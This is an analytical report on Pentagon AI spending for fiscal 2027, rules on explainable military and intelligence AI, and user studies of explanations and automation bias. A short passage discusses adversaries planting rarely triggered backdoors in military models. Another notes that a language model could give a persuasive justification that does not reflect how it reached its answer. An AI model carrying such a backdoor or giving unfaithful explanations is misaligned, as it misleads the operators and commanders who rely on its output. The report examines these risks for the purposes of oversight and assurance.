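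The $350 billion looks unlikely to pass. McDougal reported in August that three of the four defence committees had released bills, none of which included it. Republicans were discussing a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for the costs of the war with Iran, particularly replacing munitions. In early December President Trump insisted that his request "cannot be cut!", but Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the reconciliation bill appeared to have reached a dead end. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes an increased risk that the Pentagon will have to run on stopgap funding all year.

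In a bill that has not become law, the Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed to preserve part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into ordinary appropriations. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. That is about 6% of the mandatory money requested for the group, but 13 times what it received in fiscal 2026. The committee also cut shipbuilding and research accounts to make room for the transfer, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*.

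Appropriators in both chambers dislike paying for recurring needs with one-time money. The House committee called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. Even if Congress approved the whole AI request, much of it might remain unspent for some time.

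The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising its drone work. In October it began to fold the autonomous warfare group into a task force under Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The task force is meant to help create an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is expected to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command needs authority from Congress, but that, according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass a law.

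*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up money is supposed to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Doing so would be better evidence of its priorities than a request for extra money, which requires no sacrifice.

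### Comparing the request with earlier years

The 2027 request is a poor guide to growth because the figures for earlier years also measure different things. Congress appropriated $839.2 billion for the Pentagon's main activities in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). McDougal includes about $152 billion more from the 2025 reconciliation law in the total enacted for fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2025, the military operated under a continuing resolution for the full year for the first time.

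For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone work, $16.5 billion in all. The 2027 request of $74.6 billion is about 4.5 times as much. ExecutiveGov, however, describes the new request as triple fiscal 2026 spending, which implies spending of about $25 billion that year. Most likely, Congress provided more than the Pentagon requested, perhaps through reconciliation, although the two calculations may also define drones differently.

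The $46 billion for AI infrastructure has no useful baseline. The Pentagon already owned AI chips in 2025 and 2026, but it paid for them from scattered accounts, and the only budget line that names the new programme was zero in those years. A growth rate calculated from that line would be infinite and would not show how much more computing the Pentagon would have.

### DARPA and the technology companies

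DARPA says it has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. The statement dates from about 2024, so the average was at least $330 million a year over roughly six years. The $46 billion request for computing is about 23 times that six-year total, but the ratio is a poor measure of the Pentagon's priorities because a large computing centre costs far more than a research team. The Maven request is a better comparison. The Pentagon wants to spend more than $1.5 billion in a single year on access to one commercial product, about three-quarters of what DARPA says it spent on AI over six years.

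Individual research awards are much smaller still. An award of $10 million, enough to support a large university project, is 0.019% of the $53.6 billion autonomy request. Awards of this size are very hard to see in a budget that reports its main items in billions.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend several hundred billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips. The Pentagon's $46 billion is less than a tenth of that, even though it covers several years, and Congress has not approved it.

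These categories don't match well. The companies' capital spending includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI and leaves out most researchers' salaries. Much of their computing power also serves paying customers, including the Pentagon. Of the Pentagon's $46 billion, $12.3 billion is for operation and maintenance, much of which a company would probably count as running costs. Removing that $12.3 billion leaves $33.7 billion. Adding AI spending hidden in other military programmes would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

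The Pentagon no longer leads in total spending on AI, and the gap is too wide for these adjustments to change that. It could still be the leading funder of certain kinds of university research, including some that companies neglect, but the large budget lines don't show whether it is.

### How much goes to understanding models

None of the unclassified descriptions of the $102.5 billion mentions research into why models decide as they do, so none of the money can be identified as funding for explanation or interpretability. The description of collaborative autonomy does include developing and testing the controls and interfaces, and such tests could contribute to assurance.

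The Pentagon may still fund research on explanation and assurance, which would normally appear at DARPA, IARPA and the service laboratories. A rough estimate can start with DARPA's $330 million a year for AI. Explanation and assurance are among several topics in that portfolio. If they receive between 5% and 25% of the money, DARPA spends about $17 million to $83 million a year on them. If the other agencies together spend anywhere from almost nothing to as much as DARPA, the total is between $17 million and about $170 million a year.

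Research on understanding models accounts for between 0.03% and 0.3% of the $58.5 billion request for AI and command and control. If Congress does not approve the mandatory funding, the total falls to between $9.6 billion and $12.5 billion, and the share rises to between 0.1% and 1.8%. The Pentagon would then appear to give this research several times more priority, even though funding for it had not increased.

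The estimate is weak because the 5% and 25% are guesses, DARPA's $2 billion is a minimum, and its spending before 2024 may differ from its spending in fiscal 2027. Classified research could also change the result. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that understanding models accounts for a large share of the visible money. For the upper figure to reach 10% of even the smallest denominator, spending would have to be about $960 million a year, nearly three times DARPA's average for all AI.

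A small share does not necessarily indicate neglect, because explanation methods can be cheap to develop, and a few good researchers may achieve more than a large data center. However, experiments on the internals of very large models need a lot of computing power. Some of the sovereign infrastructure could support that work if the Pentagon reserved time for it, but the published description contains no such commitment.

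### What budgets cannot show

Some of the missing information is secret. The overview gives the $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence in one sentence and refers readers to more highly classified material for details. Even less is public about intelligence spending. The Senate committee's figure of nearly $1.1 trillion covers both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The published yearly totals for national and military intelligence have almost no breakdown, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of its budget the CIA or NSA spends on AI, let alone on checking the reasons for a model's output.

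AI can also be part of a larger system. The Department of War request for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, includes software to connect all its sensors and interceptors, and $174.3 million for DARPA. Either might involve AI, but the document doesn't list AI spending separately. The munitions section also covers advanced autonomous weapons, which do not count towards the $102.5 billion. Calculating total military AI spending would require dividing the cost of such systems between software and hardware, and there is no agreed way to do that.

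Even Congress sometimes lacks detailed budget information. Breaking Defense's *FY26 defense bill boosts budget by $8B* (2026) reports that appropriators complained in January 2026 that the Pentagon had not supplied enough information about $23 billion that an earlier reconciliation law had given to Golden Dome. They said they could not properly assess the resources available to particular parts of the programme.

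Name changes also make spending harder to track. The Pentagon's effort to field cheap drones has gone from Replicator to the autonomous warfare group to a task force in about three years. The change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" came after the Pentagon had published its 2027 request, so the 2028 documents may use the new term throughout. Anyone who searches both years for "artificial intelligence" could then wrongly conclude that spending had collapsed.

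Nor can a budget reveal whether the money produced anything useful. DARPA's exact accounts for Strategic Computing did not settle that question either.

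## Why defence and intelligence rules demand understandable decisions

The Pentagon's budget documents show almost no funding for research into why models make the decisions they do. Official rules are better evidence of what the agencies say they need. Several call for systems or judgements that people can understand, but they differ on who has to understand what.

### Directive 3000.09

Officials who want to build or buy an autonomous weapon must follow the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets but should engage only those an operator has selected. Directive 3000.09 permits both kinds. Its main condition is that the design must let commanders and operators exercise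 "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though its glossary does not define "appropriate".

Only one line of the rules covers explanation. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm an unintended attack or a hijacked weapon could do. Under this wording, somebody must be able to explain the technology, but the machine doesn't have to explain each decision, and that person could be an engineer who never goes near a battlefield. A separate rule for operators requires readily understandable controls, for example ones that show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A soldier could still know how to start and stop a weapon without knowing why it picked a particular vehicle.

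The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "traceable", meaning that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it works. Good record-keeping can meet much of this requirement. Software rules that took effect in September 2026 apply a similar idea to code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must record the models, versions and significant data sets they used, and must treat AI-written code as unverified. Records of where the photos were taken might have exposed the problem with the tank classifier that relied on sand, but they would not have established what the classifier used.

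Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding, unless an exemption applies. Each review has its own list of seven points. The lists cover testing, safety, legal review and human judgement, and refer to the ethical principles, but neither contains the word "explainable". A weapon could pass both reviews without anyone asking why it chose its targets in testing.

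Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. This last exclusion could matter most for AI that advises people, because software that gives a commander a list of likely targets may not count as a weapon, even if its errors determine who dies. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants clearer definitions but thinks an update would be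 enough.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, although experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest revision to January 2023. A new version might not be published immediately. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, and it has not released the document even though it is unclassified, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

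### Legal review of weapons

Directive 3000.09 also requires lawyers to review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that a service plans to buy or modify. This requirement rests partly on a July 2020 law of war directive, which the Department of War's *DTM-26-001* (2026) still listed as a reference in June 2026. Lawyers ask, among other things, whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot direct it at a military target. The answer depends largely on how accurately the weapon falls if it is an ordinary bomb, but if it picks its own targets, the answer also depends on what its model responds to. A lawyer who saw only the tank classifier's perfect score at its two original sites would have had no reason to object.

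To speed up reviews of weapons that shoot down drones, Hegseth told lawyers in a memo of 28 September 2026 to finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days is enough time to read a test report but usually too short to commission new tests. The memo also exempts passive sensors and other equipment that is not a weapon from extensive review. This exemption makes sense for a simple microphone, but less so for a sensor whose software decides whether a distant object is a drone or a passenger aircraft.

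### The intelligence analysts' standard

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the standards for written intelligence analysis in the United States. The 2015 text is about analysts, not AI. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives and argue logically. The directive also defines common phrases numerically, so "roughly even chance" means 45–55%, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is separate from likelihood, so an analyst can call an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant.

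ICD 203 requires more than Directive 3000.09 in one respect, because it applies to each important judgement and not just to the system as a whole. But it requires reasons that support the conclusion, and these may differ from what led the analyst to it. An analyst who starts with a hunch and later finds good evidence for it has complied. A language model could likewise reach an answer in one way and then write a well-sourced argument for it. The argument might satisfy ICD 203 without faithfully explaining the model's computation.

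The June memorandum required the intelligence agencies to align their policies with it, so the standard or related guidance may change.

### From interpretability to control

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to asking for faithful explanations. It says that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a specific output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme led by DARPA. The White House budget office's research priorities for fiscal 2027 also include interpretability and controllability, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*.

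The June 2026 memorandum does not mention interpretability or explanation. It replaced a national security memorandum from the Biden administration and left the Action Plan unchanged. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it, and steerability means that they can shape its "internal behavior" to pursue set objectives. Steerability does not require interpretability, because a developer can retrain a model until it behaves differently without knowing what changed inside. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to prepare standard testing methods. An agency could try to establish all four properties mainly through tests, though the omission of interpretability doesn't prove that the White House has lost interest in understanding models.

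The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against Anthropic, which refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Even with full control over a supplier's system, an agency might not know why a model recommended a target.

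### Stated rules and actual practice

Agencies do not always follow their own rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and compared the projects with six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 memo, which does not have the force of a directive. Most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

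Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This may be a good sign, since a team that finds no risks may not have looked. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the Pentagon. The staffing figures are more worrying. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. In January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

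Compliance with Directive 3000.09 is hard to check. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons officials approved or rejected, or on what grounds.

### Five arguments for understanding a model

The Action Plan's argument is about predicting failure in new conditions. It assumes that war will produce conditions the testers did not try, and that a model's behaviour in them will depend on which features of its input it uses. Anyone who knows that the tank classifier relies on sand can predict that it will fail on tarmac without needing a photograph of a tank there. The argument also assumes, more doubtfully, that studying the model reveals such dependence more reliably or cheaply than additional tests would.

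The June memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use of AI. An essay on command responsibility on The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds three policy formulas for human control among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. The argument is that a person must answer for the use of force, but blaming someone is fair only if they could have foreseen the harm, which requires some understanding of the system. That understanding may be modest. A commander who knows that testers tried the tank classifier at only two sites knows enough to deserve blame for using it at a third. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. If the monitor has only seconds to react, much of the responsibility moves back to whoever decided to deploy the system.

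An intelligence judgement needs to identify its source so that readers can decide how much to rely on it. The assumption is that support for a claim depends on where the information came from, and that five reports from one informant are worth little more than one. If readers don't know where a judgement came from, they can't tell whether it is new evidence or repeats information they already have.

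The argument from sabotage holds only if an enemy can plant a backdoor whose trigger is too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a million triggers are equally likely, testing 10,000 different ones gives a 1% chance of finding the right one. The sabotage must also leave a detectable trace inside the model, and only experiments can show whether it does. Finding that trace would require inspectors with access to the weights, and an explanation on an operator's screen would not help.

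Understanding could also help a military anticipate how an adversary's systems will behave. If an enemy drone recognises vehicles by the ground beneath them, drivers can park somewhere else. The June memorandum tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies. The benefit depends on an agency obtaining the enemy's model or a very similar one, and on the enemy not retraining it in the meantime. The same reasoning makes open research awkward, since whatever an American laboratory publishes about American models may help the other side.

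### A correct judgement without a source

Suppose an analyst is watching a brigade that may move to a border. From its past behaviour, she estimates a 25% chance that it will. An informant then says that it will move. Informants of this kind report a move in 60% of cases where one is coming and 20% of cases where none is. The report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, from 1:3 to 1:1, which raises the probability to 50%. An AI system with the same record also predicts a move but gives no source. The brigade will in fact move, but the analyst can't know that yet.

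If the system used evidence independent of the informant, the odds of the move triple again to 3 to 1, or 75%, which is "likely" in ICD 203's terms. If it found the informant's report in a shared database and repeated it, the probability stays at 50%, a "roughly even chance". The system's record of accuracy cannot show which case applies, because it measures only how often the system is right.

Without access to the system's weights, the analyst can remove the informant's report from the input and ask again several times. If the prediction disappears, it depended on the report. If it persists, the system has some other basis for it, which could be a copy or summary of the same report elsewhere in the data.

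If the analyst has no time to check, staying silent could be worse than reporting, and ICD 203 requires analysis to be timely. She should report a roughly even chance, based on the informant. She can add that an AI system with a known record agrees, but that she has not traced its reasons. She should not write "likely" as if two independent sources had agreed. A reader deciding whether to evacuate a border post may act at 50% anyway, but one considering a pre-emptive strike should care a great deal about the difference between "roughly even" and "likely".

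One correct prediction would be a poor reason to stop asking for sources, though her colleagues will be tempted to trust the system more when the brigade moves. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that the system was right 90% or 60% of the time. The correct prediction raises the probability that it is right 90% of the time from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

### The case that testing is enough

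Commanders already rely on judgements that nobody can inspect. An experienced officer who senses an ambush may be unable to explain why, and the reasons he later gives an inquiry may be sincere but wrong. He is still promoted on his record, without anyone examining how his brain works. Demanding more from a machine could deprive soldiers of a better tool merely because it is unfamiliar.

Armed forces also certify weapons by testing them. A soldier who fires a guided missile probably doesn't know how its seeker works, but trusts it because testers fired others like it and counted the hits. Directive 3000.09 devotes far more text to testing than to explanation. Tests directly measure whether a weapon hits what it should. In the tank example, testing with a few dozen photographs of tanks on tarmac would have exposed the fault, probably with less work than any study of the weights.

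Explanations take time as well. An operator who receives 90 alerts an hour and spends 20 seconds reading each explanation will use half the hour that way. A crew defending a ship against missiles may not have 20 seconds to spare. Understandable models may also be less accurate. If a service replaces an opaque model that errs 3% of the time with a simpler one that errs 5% of the time, it will make 20 more errors in every 1,000 decisions, and some of them may kill people.

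Worse, the explanation may be false, like the highlighted turret in the tank example. An operator with no explanation at least knows that he lacks one, but experiments have found that explanations can mislead people into trusting answers they would otherwise have questioned.

A soldier may not understand a missile's seeker, but its designers do, and they can use physics to predict how fog or heat will affect it. They then use tests to check their theory. The developers of a large neural network have no comparable theory, so they must rely much more on tests, and statistics limits what any practical number of tests can establish. Testers would also think to run the inexpensive test on tarmac only if they suspected that the model was responding to the ground. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as summer or winter and day or night, produce 1,024 combinations. Knowing what the model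 responds to could help testers choose among them. This matters because an enemy will look for the combinations they missed.

People are opaque too, but commanders have long experience of how tired or frightened people make mistakes. They can also question, retrain or prosecute an officer. Different people also make different mistakes. If ten reviewers independently miss a danger 10% of the time, all ten will miss it once in ten billion cases. Ten identical copies of a model with the same error rate, given the same image, will all miss it once in ten. Real reviewers share training and prejudices, so their advantage is much smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Shared errors are a good reason to avoid using one model everywhere, but a weaker reason to require that its decisions be explainable.

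The objection about time applies mainly to explanations that operators read during a fight. Engineers can study a model months before anyone uses it, and investigators can study it after an accident. The phrase "relevant personnel" in Directive 3000.09 is broad enough to include both groups.

The danger of false explanations is harder to dismiss. It isn't a reason to reject explanations that accurately reflect how a model reached its decision, but an agency that demands explanations without testing their accuracy will reward contractors for producing persuasive ones. Until such tests are available, it would probably be better to give operators error rates measured in the conditions they are working in, and to leave explanations to specialists who can check them against the model.

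## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

DARPA began testing explanations on users years before the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 called for explainable technologies. It conceived its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a software toolkit that came out of it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA's call for proposals, defines the intended beneficiary as a person who depends on a system's output but did not build the system. An intelligence analyst, for instance, might need to know why an algorithm flagged some activity for investigation.

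### The design of DARPA's programme

DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It regarded deep neural networks as the most accurate models and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate the trade-off in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with a chart they call "notional", so the methods' positions on it are not measurements. The assumption was reasonable in 2016, and DARPA hedged against being wrong by funding methods across the whole range.

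Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable models and interfaces that present explanations to users. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. XAITK describes these as the programme's three technical areas.

The teams worked on two military problems. In data analysis, a system searches a large collection of images, video and text for events such as two trucks being loaded, and an analyst decides which ones to report. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out simulated missions, and an operator reviews its behaviour before deciding which tasks to give it next. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

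For the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problems, which ranged from cooking videos to the strategy game StarCraft II. This let the teams start quickly but made it impossible to rank their methods by comparing scores.

The evaluation plan was more rigorous. Each team was to test its system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and to test a conventional opaque system as a control. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, while comparing it with the conventional system shows whether making the model explainable reduced its accuracy.

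DARPA wanted several measures because an explanation can succeed on one and fail on another. Users rated how clear and useful the explanations were. Researchers tested users' understanding of the system (their "mental model"), partly by asking them to predict what it would do in a new situation. They also measured how well users performed the task and whether users knew when to trust the system.

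### Four ways to explain a model

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. One way to make it is to cover each part in turn and record how far the model's score falls. After its first training step, the tank classifier gave the outline a weight of 0.3 and the ground 0.5, so a clear tank on sand scored 0.8. Hiding the ground lowers that score more than hiding the outline does, so an accurate map would colour the sand most strongly. A team at the contractor Raytheon BBN combined this kind of highlighting with sentences. Its system might label an object a bicycle, give its two wheels and handlebars as the reason, and highlight the regions that had influenced the answer.

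Explanation by example shows the user cases that the model treats the same way as the new one. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried this on scans for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is a common battlefield injury. Their method chose the images that would best explain the model's decision to a person. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 DARPA presentation, that radiologists could then predict the model's answer more effectively than they could identify the condition. They had a good mental model of how it worked, but a doctor treating a soldier needs to diagnose the condition.

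Another approach is to train a simple surrogate model to copy an opaque model's answers, and then explain the surrogate. Researchers at Texas A&M University used deep networks for prediction and simpler models for explanation, on material that included Twitter posts and news websites. However, a surrogate can give the same answers for different reasons. For example, a surrogate that used only the outline would agree with the fully trained tank classifier on 80% of photographs from the original two sites, even though the ground determined all of the classifier's answers.

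Autonomous systems need a different kind of explanation because they make long sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The Palo Alto Research Center worked on a simulated drone. The center's interface traced the drone's flight on a map and divided the path into segments that it could explain separately. Other tools let users examine the drone's competence and predict how it would perform on a mission.

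### What DARPA's user studies found

By 2021 the programme's studies had involved 12,700 people, according to Turek. About 10,800 of them took part without supervision, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave only the decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to be useful. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse, and measures of how effective explanations were could change over time.

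Turek's summary gives no effect sizes, so a reader can't tell what share of errors the explanations prevented. The only report it cites for these lessons is a May 2019 evaluation of the first phase, so some of the lessons may come from the period when every team was using its own test problem.

Individual teams reported more encouraging results. Rutgers found that examples helped people reason more accurately about a model and, with familiar kinds of images, judge when to trust it. SRI International found a substantial improvement in task performance in its early studies. These were the developers' own accounts, roughly a year into a four-year programme.

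Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation methods to improve a classifier without needing a person to read the explanations. Their system checked whether the evidence behind a classification resembled the evidence seen in training, and corrected some initial mistakes. Accuracy on similar types of aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9%, a small gain but a counterexample to the idea that explainability always reduces accuracy. Berkeley researchers also let people give a self-driving system written rules. This made the car safer and raised people's trust significantly more than explanations alone did, which suggests that being able to correct a machine may matter more to users than hearing its reasons.

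The programme's insistence on testing explanations with people was unusual and remains so. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research centre, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 126, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. The researchers had expected 30% or 40%, according to the laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*. A keyword search will have missed some studies, but it would have to have missed thousands to change the conclusion. The evidence supports the claim that defence agencies lead on this point, because DARPA required its teams to run tests that most of the field skipped.

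### Automation bias and persuasive explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. A user may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that this bias weakens the user's control over the system. Giving a person the final decision is therefore a poor safeguard if that person tends to approve whatever the system recommends.

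*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes users who never check easily available contrary evidence from users who know about it and follow the machine anyway. An explanation might prompt the first group to look at the evidence. It is less clear how it would help people who have already seen it.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misinterpreting information from their combat system.

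An explanation can make people less likely to reject right advice but more likely to accept wrong advice. Suppose an analyst has to sort 100 vehicles into military and civilian, and a system gives her the right answer for 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. When the system adds a fluent paragraph of reasons to every recommendation, she accepts 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice.

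| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 88 |
| Vehicles sorted correctly | 84 | 84 |

With the explanations, she trusts the system more but is no more accurate. She gets four more vehicles right because she accepts more good advice, and four more wrong because she accepts more bad advice. If a study measured only trust or agreement, the explanations would appear to be a success. If the bad advice labels civilian vehicles as military, her target list now includes four more civilian vehicles.

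In general, let π be the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice she accepts and *w* the share of wrong advice she accepts. When there are only two possible answers, her accuracy is

π*r* + (1 − π)(1 − *w*)

An explanation that raises *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w* improves her accuracy only if πΔ*r* is greater than (1 − π)Δ*w*. At π = 0.8, her agreement with wrong advice must rise by less than four points for each point of extra agreement with right advice. If the system moves to unfamiliar terrain and is right only half the time, that limit falls to one point. An explanation that made no difference in a trial could therefore do harm in a war. With the same acceptance rates as before, her accuracy on the unfamiliar terrain would be 75% without the explanations and 67.5% with them.

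### An experiment with West Point cadets

Few experiments on automation bias have used military participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point either 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

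In the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI knowledge.

Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can identify the aircraft has good reason to ignore a machine that gets it wrong. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the public was exposed to AI in the three years between the two surveys. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military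 right now".

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was the more common error. That conclusion is doubtful because their count appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy trials each, and the AI gave advice in 44% of trials. That makes about 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 they counted. If the count does include agreements, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as rejecting good advice. The automation bias figures are more reliable, because a cadet could switch to the AI's wrong answer only after first disagreeing with it.

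The experiment did not test explanations, but it varied whether participants were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after the stronger description and 4.6% after the weaker one, while the public responded almost the same way to both. A commander would want an officer to pay attention to test results, but the advice here was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to an unsupported claim. A contractor's unsupported assurance could mislead a careful officer in the same way.

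### Newer experiments on explanations and over-reliance

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Their participants were civilians solving puzzles, but the design addresses the question that DARPA's summary left vague. In the first of three experiments, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in abstract visual patterns. They first answered alone, then could revise their choice after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing either a heat map or a written explanation.

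Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after they saw the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by copying its answers.

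The second experiment split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. The AI answered six of them correctly. People working alone scored 24.6%, while the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no statistically significant difference to scores. When the AI was wrong, people who saw written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. With 20 people in each group, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

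The third experiment produced the opposite result. Eighty people, again in groups of 20, answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right 60% of the time:

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
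| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

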